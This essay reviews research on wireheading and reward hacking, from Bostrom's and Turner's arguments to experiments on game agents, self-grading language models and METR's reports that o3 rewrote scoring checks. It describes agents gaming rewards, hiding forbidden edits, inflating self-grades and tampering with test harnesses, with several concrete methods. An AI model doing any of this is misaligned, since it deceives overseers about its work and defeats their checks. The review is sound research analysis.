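Some readers of *Superintelligence 12* object that sensible minds don't maximise. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people look for an option that is good enough and move on. If our machine accepted any plan that promised at least 95 steps of reward, a 1 per cent risk would be acceptable and it would do nothing more. One reader proposes something like this for the paperclip maker, which could stop when it was between 89 and 95 per cent certain. Another replies that Bostrom considered very similar limits and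 still thought the AI would be extremely difficult to constrain. The objection does show that stupor is possible, if the designers manage to build in such a threshold and the machine doesn't remove it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a broader objection, which the reading group quotes. He thinks that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection gave some primates a taste for domination, but intelligence alone doesn't create desires. Pinker is right about that, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a taste for domination. His machine's goal is to keep one number high, and other people's power to switch it off puts that number at risk.

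*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner's doctoral thesis, gives a mathematical version of the argument. It proves that under certain conditions the best possible policies (rules for choosing actions) tend to seek power, in particular when somebody can shut the agent down. Turner also speculates that such policies tend to seek nearly all available resources. But he cautions that machines rarely learn the best possible policies, and in the same year he argued against the assumption that a trained machine would have reward as its goal.

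### Whether a trained system would want the switch

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter write, "Reinforcement learning (RL) agents are designed to maximize reward." Researchers say this often. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had remarked that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if such agents made plans to maximise future reward. Turner thought the problem was worse than sloppy talk. He wrote that many experts believed it, and that he had believed it too, even after a doctorate on the theory.

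His 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", concerns training methods that work like Africa and Ting's update rule, in which a high reward makes the behaviour before it more likely. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was going on inside the robot at the time, such as recognising a crisp packet and reaching for it, and none of that was about the button. If the robot later comes to understand what the button does, it would be able to predict that pressing it over and over would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. If its decisions are still about rubbish, this prediction gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

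This is close to Yudkowsky's "Uh oh" argument of 2001, which needed an AI whose goals already concerned something outside itself. Turner adds an account of how ordinary training might produce such goals. (It is a little ironic that in 2025 he named a later essay of Yudkowsky's as a prominent case of the mistake.)

The rats' behavior is consistent with Turner's account, since they became eager for the lever only after their first bursts of current. Turner accepts that the same could happen to a machine. If it hit its reward button by accident early in training, it would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the machine can predict what pressing it would do.

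Whether a system learns to tamper with its reward therefore depends heavily on whether it ever tries to during training. Suppose training lasts a million attempts at a task. If the system tampers by chance once in a billion attempts, there is about one chance in a thousand that any tampering will occur and could be reinforced. If it is inclined to try tampering once in ten thousand attempts, there will be about 100 opportunities for reinforcement, and each success makes the next more likely.

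An objection to Turner is that mathematicians have proved that some learning methods end up with the best policy for their reward. The usual proofs use a table that lists the value of every situation. If a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 100, takes ten steps to reach, and the value shrinks by a tenth with each step back, the trip is worth about 35 at the starting point. The agent will therefore leave behind a pizza worth 10 and set off for the drug. But it learns to do this only if it has explored everything, including the drug. Turner replies that a real machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so these theorems tell us little about real training.

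Another argument is that training keeps whatever gets high reward, so it will produce something that seeks reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people do not spend their lives maximising how many they have. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. These points rebut the claim that training must produce a reward-seeker, but they don't show that it won't.

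Critics have mostly replied that Turner's account covers too few systems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted for AI safety researchers, the essayist Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that predict how much reward each plan will bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction. Turner agrees that AIXI does this, but doubts that AIXI resembles anything people will build. The line between systems that pursue reward and those that don't is also less firm than Turner's essay suggests, because a simple training method can produce a system that has learned to plan, and that system could plan to get reward.

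Tomasik describes a similar boundary between animals that learn only by association and animals that have explicit beliefs about how their actions will affect their future rewards. An animal with such beliefs may go out into the cold because it saw another animal digging and expects food there. It could in principle seek out a reward it had never experienced, which the rats in Olds's laboratory had no chance to do.

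### The exchange of 2025

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He answered in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He argued that a model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem is looking for an unintended way to pass, but need not care about the reward that training gives for passing. He also cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model hardly ever altered its own reward function when it could have.

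Turner withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that a system has not yet learned about reward early in training, so early training cannot strengthen thoughts about it. That may be true of rats and children, but a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text, including text about reward, before reinforcement learning begins. It may also have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and act accordingly. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

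He would count himself wrong if somebody published a system that, given a clear choice, chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been told or trained by example to do so. A system could fall well short of this demanding test and still be dangerous.

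One reply under the post makes roughly this argument. The commenter thinks models such as OpenAI's o3 "want", in a weak sense, to solve the task. But "the task" as they understand it is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant, so tampering with the test code counts as solving it. Such a model probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward, but if the tendency grew, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons.

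Another commenter asks whether the distinction matters, because once a model has been trained and released, there is usually no reward signal left to seize. A true reward-seeker might then behave incoherently, which would at least be easy to notice. The answer in the thread is that future systems may keep learning after release and so would still have a reward signal. The distinction also affects what engineers should do now, since protecting the reward mechanism is much more urgent if models would try to tamper with it.

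The commenters also disagree about what human behavior suggests about machines. One says that nobody expects a machine to care about literal reward, for the same reason that evolution hasn't made people want to fill test tubes with copies of their DNA. Another finds it quite plausible that a machine would, because people get addicted to drugs and many would try wireheading if they could do it reliably. This commenter argues that most people avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way of getting reward over a lifetime. A third adds that drugs cripple the user, whereas a machine that pursues its reward may become more capable.

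Turner's main point, that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the system's goal, seems sound. His prediction is less secure than it was in 2022, because he has given up the best reason for thinking that reward-seeking would never occur during training and so never be reinforced.

### Whether anything has to be felt

The argument doesn't depend on the machine feeling pleasure, although The Next Web calls a machine that administers its own rewards a "super-junkie" and writes of its "state of bliss". The calculation about being cut off and the agent's reasoning about the card and the camera are the same whether a reward of 1 feels wonderful or like nothing.

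Yampolskiy separates behaviour from feeling most clearly when he discusses punishment. A programmer can punish a machine by subtracting points, but he sees no reason to believe the machine would find this painful. Yet he warns that trying to take away points it has already collected could provoke a dangerous defensive reaction, which we would take as a sign of distress in an animal.

Turner blames the word "reward" for some of the confusion, because in ordinary English it suggests something pleasant. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead. He says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's own learning signals, but doubts they are the same. De Font Reaulx, in 2026 slides on what reward corresponds to in people, gives two requirements for any answer. It should be simple enough for an innate signal to provide, so that the brain can learn from it, and it should be something of basic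 value that a person tries to achieve. Pleasure might meet both requirements, but a number that updates a program meets only the first unless the program also pursues it.

Feeling does matter to one argument about machines, the comparison with drugs. Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If people would try a wire for the pleasure, we can infer little from their interest about a machine that feels nothing. If people get hooked because each dose strengthens the urge for the next, as Berridge's work on wanting suggests, the comparison is more apt, since training can strengthen a machine's tendencies without any feeling.

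Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that what happens inside a computer could matter morally. His example, in the same chapter, is an AI that simulates human minds to study their psychology and then destroys them. He calls this "mind crime" and lists it separately from wireheading. The possible victims are the simulated people, whether or not the AI enjoys its reward.

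## Experiments with learning systems

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI's developers assumed that a high score would still mean a well-sailed race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

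The Next Web compares this boat to Olds's rats and calls what they have in common "wireheading". That use fits only the broad sense of the word, and it stretches it. The agent earned every point under the game's rules, by steering and timing its turns, and never interfered with the mechanism that counted the points, whereas the rat's current bypassed everything that normally earns a reward. Calling the boat a wirehead would extend the term to any agent that faithfully follows a badly written reward function.

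DeepMind (2020) traces the loop to a "shaping reward", a reward given along the way to make a long task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they cancel out over any loop, so that a boat that returns to where it started has gained nothing. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, letting people judge its runs, and training it on many racing games so that it learns what races are usually for. These remedies would all give the agent a better goal, but they would not protect the score counter, which the agent had not tampered with.

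Other cases are closer to the robot that covers its camera. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper from 2017 that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as reward hacking, but it meets Armstrong's test for wireheading because the gripper corrupted the picture meant to measure its grip. Metoyer cites a 2026 experiment by Hilda Osei in which an agent in a simulated cleaning task earned nearly the maximum reward by gaming a cheap sensor but never achieved the real objective.

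### Small worlds with two scores

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents problems like these as puzzles on small grids. Some puzzles have two scores, a visible reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. Two learning agents of the time became good at collecting the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score. According to the paper, this was expected because neither agent had a mechanism for dealing with the difference between the two scores.

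Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the puzzles to four language models. One puzzle is a small boat race, with arrows marking the way round a track. GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto an arrow for the reward and back off again, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track. The prompts did not state the aim, so GPT-5-mini may have misunderstood the game. But when Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose only from −9 to 22. The Thinking model had scored 48 without being told.

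In the puzzle closest to strict wireheading, the model waters tomatoes on a grid and is rewarded for how many look watered. One square makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini got a visible reward of about 13 and a hidden score of about 3, and Çağatan and Zhao consider this gap consistent with the model using that square. It can't have used it for long, since the maximum visible reward is about 55, and it is unclear from the scores whether it went there on purpose. In another puzzle, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score because it walked onto a tile that shut it down, which it had mistaken for something to collect.

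Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. This widened the gap between the two scores, because the models kept using the first strategy that earned reward and did not find a safer one.

### A snake and its drug

Behzadan and colleagues wanted to know whether a learning agent could become addicted. They started from a 2004 model of drug addiction by A. David Redish. In a common type of learning program, the value the program assigns to a situation rises when the reward is better than predicted and stops rising once the prediction is right. Redish proposed that cocaine produces a "better than predicted" signal that no prediction can cancel, so the value of taking the drug keeps rising.

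Behzadan and colleagues had an agent play Snake on an eight-by-eight grid. Eating a seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer, and the game ended when the snake hit a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that, in two of three experiments, gave a larger reward than a seed but lengthened the snake much more.

| Experiment | Reward for the drug | Squares added to the snake | Reward per square added |
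|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 120 | 8 | 15 |

They define addiction as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of total reward. An addicted snake would keep choosing the drug even though seeds, at 20 per square, would earn it more in the long run.

Agents with no rewarding drug on the board scored significantly higher. But the agents in the other two experiments ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, a difference that was not significant. An agent that always headed for the nearer item would produce a similar count. The result seems more like poor learning than compulsion, and Behzadan and colleagues themselves suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy, which more exploration could fix.

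The experiments also don't test the formula they were meant to check. Behzadan and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees addiction:

(k − 1) / γ > number of free squares at the start

where k is the drug's reward divided by the seed's, and γ is the discount for each step of delay, here 0.9. The board starts with 60 free squares. They say that the third experiment meets the condition, but with k = 6 the left-hand side is only about 5.6. The drug would have to pay more than 55 times as much as a seed. Addiction could still occur below that level, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but these runs neither confirm nor refute it.

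The model also omits the most distinctive part of Redish's theory, because the snake's drug gives an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict. The agent collects this reward under the rules of the game, without altering the reward mechanism, so its behavior is wireheading only in the broad sense.

### A language model that grades itself

Africa and Ting ran a cleaner test of strict wireheading by letting a model's own grade set its reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each training run cycled through 100 examples.

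The design has three conditions, and the comparison between two of them does most of the work.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score | No grade to inflate |
| Honest | Yes | The external score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Grade inflation is the model's average grade minus its average true score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The Honest and Selfgrade models saw the same prompt and graded themselves in the same way, but only the Selfgrade models' grades counted toward their reward. Connecting the grade to the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation in the last row. The other 0.55 appeared without that connection, because the models were overconfident about their summaries.

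When Llama wrote summaries under Selfgrade, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The summaries did not improve because, under Selfgrade, a good summary and a bad one with the same grade earn the same reward. Once nearly every answer earns 0.95, the running average of past rewards is also about 0.95, so the difference between each new reward and that average is close to zero and the model more or less stops learning.

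Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that the expected reward for honest work is lower on an ambiguous task, which makes the certain reward for a high grade more attractive. A simpler explanation would be that the models already gave their summaries high grades, so training had plenty of them to reinforce from the start, as Turner's argument requires. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

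Wireheading did not always stop a model from doing the task. Under Selfgrade, Mistral got three-quarters of its arithmetic right while still inflating its grades. It could do both because answering correctly did not prevent it from awarding itself full marks.

This is wireheading in the strict sense, though the experimenters had given the model control of its reward. The lesson for engineers, which is easy to follow, is not to let the model's grades set its reward. Africa and Ting warn that even then, a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, but they did not test this.

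### A reward that can be satisfied

One proposed fix for agents that always seek more reward is to give them needs they can satisfy, like hunger. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether a reward based on such needs is safe from tampering.

In the main task, DoorKey-8x8, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes. It also has three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step until the agent does something that relieves it. The "drive" D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step the agent receives a satiation reward equal to the fall in D, or a penalty if D has risen.

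The rewards over an episode of T steps then cancel in pairs:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D<sub>T−1</sub> − D<sub>T</sub>) = D₀ − D<sub>T</sub>

Since D can't fall below zero, the total can't exceed 0.75. An agent that lets its needs build up so it can relieve them later loses as much while they grow as it gains by relieving them. The total reward in CoastRunners had no such limit, so the boat could gain more with every lap of the lagoon.

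Metoyer then gave some agents a way to tamper with their inputs. One of the game's seven actions normally does nothing, but for these agents it reset all three needs to zero.

Agents learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs when the reset was available, and in 71 of 80 when it was not. Both sets of runs used the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance events). In a second task, KeyCorridorS3R1, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

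This happened even though the agents had no incentive to give up the task. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. On each of the 200 grid layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7, so unlike Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, they were not maximising their reward.

The agents' choices remained close to random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed reset less often than an agent choosing equally among all seven actions would have, so they were not compulsive either. Metoyer's "safer summary" is that the agents failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper. Most of them had reached the goal by chance early in training. Only 7 of the 77 that reached it and later failed had partly learned to reach it before declining.

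Metoyer offers an explanation but has not tested it. An agent acting at random presses reset about once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, each need rises by only about 0.04 between presses, so the drive reaches less than one per cent of its starting value. The agent therefore collects nearly all the satiation reward without learning anything. It reaches the goal so rarely that the reward for doing so may be hard to detect among the frequent small rewards for pressing.

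Further runs show how much the results depend on the reset being free. Each row covers 20 runs of DoorKey at the slower growth rate.

| What the agent had | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 |
| Satiation reward, no reset | 20 |
| Satiation reward, free reset | 1 |
| Reset costing 0.01 a press | 3 |
| Reset costing 0.1 a press | 20 |
| Reset costing 1 a press | 20 |

The satiation reward thus helped when the agent could not fake it and hurt when it could. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small, and that agents would keep pressing and only about 3 of 20 would solve the task, but all 20 solved it. He registered his predictions before the runs and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the successful ones more believable.

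Metoyer also found a case of gaming in the runs without a reset. When needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This resembles the boat's circling, but it left the other two needs unmet, and the agents ended up with a negative satiation reward. The behavior did not persist in KeyCorridorS3R1, so it may depend on details of the task.

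Satiation is therefore only a partial solution. Capping the reward can remove the incentive to abandon a task, but a learner may still fail at the task if it can get most of the capped reward with almost no effort. Metoyer's agents had their needs met all the time, but this did not make them go towards the door.

### What a built-in lever can show

Metoyer's task and Africa and Ting's both had a built-in way to wirehead, like the lever in Olds and Milner's box. This helps when testing what causes the behavior. Metoyer could remove the reset, keep everything else the same, and see the agents recover. He could also vary how much the agents had to give up to use the reset, which nobody can do with an accidental loophole in a commercial system.

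Giving the agent a tampering action makes the experiment a weak test of whether a system would look for a way to tamper. An agent with seven actions will try the seventh within a few steps, whatever that action does. The figure of 2 in 80 therefore doesn't indicate how often larger systems would tamper.

Experiments in small environments could also understate the danger. Metoyer's agents saw a seven-by-seven patch of the grid and had no background knowledge of rewards. A language model has been trained on text about reward functions and can write the code to change one, so it doesn't depend on luck to discover how. Metoyer tried only one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout, and says the setting that encourages random exploration may greatly affect the result.

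### Agents that reach for the scorer

Programming tasks provide a more natural test, because the program that scores the work is often on the same computer as the work. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, found many cases in which OpenAI's o3 targeted the scoring program instead of solving the problem. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the following tricks, which belong to different categories.

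| What o3 did | Kind of shortcut |
|---|---|
| Found the correct answer that the scorer had already worked out, and returned it | Gaming |
| Switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the work to finish | Tampering with the scorer's input |
| Redefined "equals" so that any comparison with its answer came out true | Tampering with the scoring |
| Replaced the program that checks solutions with one that always reports success | Tampering with the scoring |

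The last three look like strict wireheading, but METR notes in a footnote that the model receives no reward for its score on these tests. The tests were not training o3, and the score it tampered with only resembled its old reward signal. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that the model learned in training to cheat for reward and carried the habit over to the tests.

The rate of reward hacking varied by task. METR caught o3 reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, which covers AI research. Overall, the behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get round and may also have led the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

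METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of races and could not have known it was doing anything wrong. After o3 produced the plan in the first row of the table, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

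Asking the model not to cheat had little effect. METR added such instructions to one task and still saw reward hacking in most runs. A one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, found reward hacking in 10 out of 10 runs. Adding a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced this to 3 out of 10. The warning is a little like Metoyer's penalty for using the reset, except that nobody enforced it. With ten runs in each condition, the drop is probably real, but the replication describes the remedy as brittle and gives no principle behind it.

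METR's explanation works only if a habit of cheating can carry over from one setting to another. *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues, supports that possibility. According to Metoyer's summary, it found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. This is closer to strict wireheading than o3's tricks, because the reward was the model's own. The result makes it less safe to assume that a model that exploits small loopholes will stop at those.

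Atinafu and Cohen (2026) later measured how much protecting the scoring script helps. In *RewardHackingAgents*, they had two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, improve a machine-learning program stored in the same folder as the script that scored it. Without being told to, the models tried to change the script in half of the runs. When the experimenters computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept elsewhere, no attempt succeeded. This protection made runs about 25 to 31 per cent longer.

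Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, including edits that a weak model could make out of confusion. They also pooled two versions of the agent, so the rate of exactly one half may mean that one version always edited the script and the other never did. Still, the reported scores in these runs were often well above the true ones, so many of the edits did inflate the result.

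*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, found far fewer attempts, in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 per cent) across fourteen models. This count includes gaming and searches for hidden answers as well as tampering. Tampering never raised a score, because the scorer used its own clean copy of the code. One model, Inkling, tried to hide forbidden edits by altering the tool that collected its changes. Attempts were not limited to the weakest models, since Argon, which had the highest rate at 5.3 per cent, was in the middle of the ranking.

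A suspicious score is not enough to show that an agent is wireheading. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test that gave full marks to an empty file, even though the test's own validity check had rejected it. The agent had not exploited anything, and the error was entirely in the scorer. In another case, an agent gamed the test but played rather well within its rules. It had to write a robust program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight each other in a computer's memory. The agent noticed that it would face the same opponent for 100 rounds and could keep notes between rounds, so it tried two stock strategies and stuck with whichever won.

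An agent that cannot edit its scorer can still try to find out how it works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand their scorer.

Tampering could do more lasting damage in agents that improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its changes from one round to the next. An ordinary cheat spoils one result, but a weakened test in the harness can let through bad changes in every later round, including changes that weaken the test further, a vulnerability that Eurisko shared.
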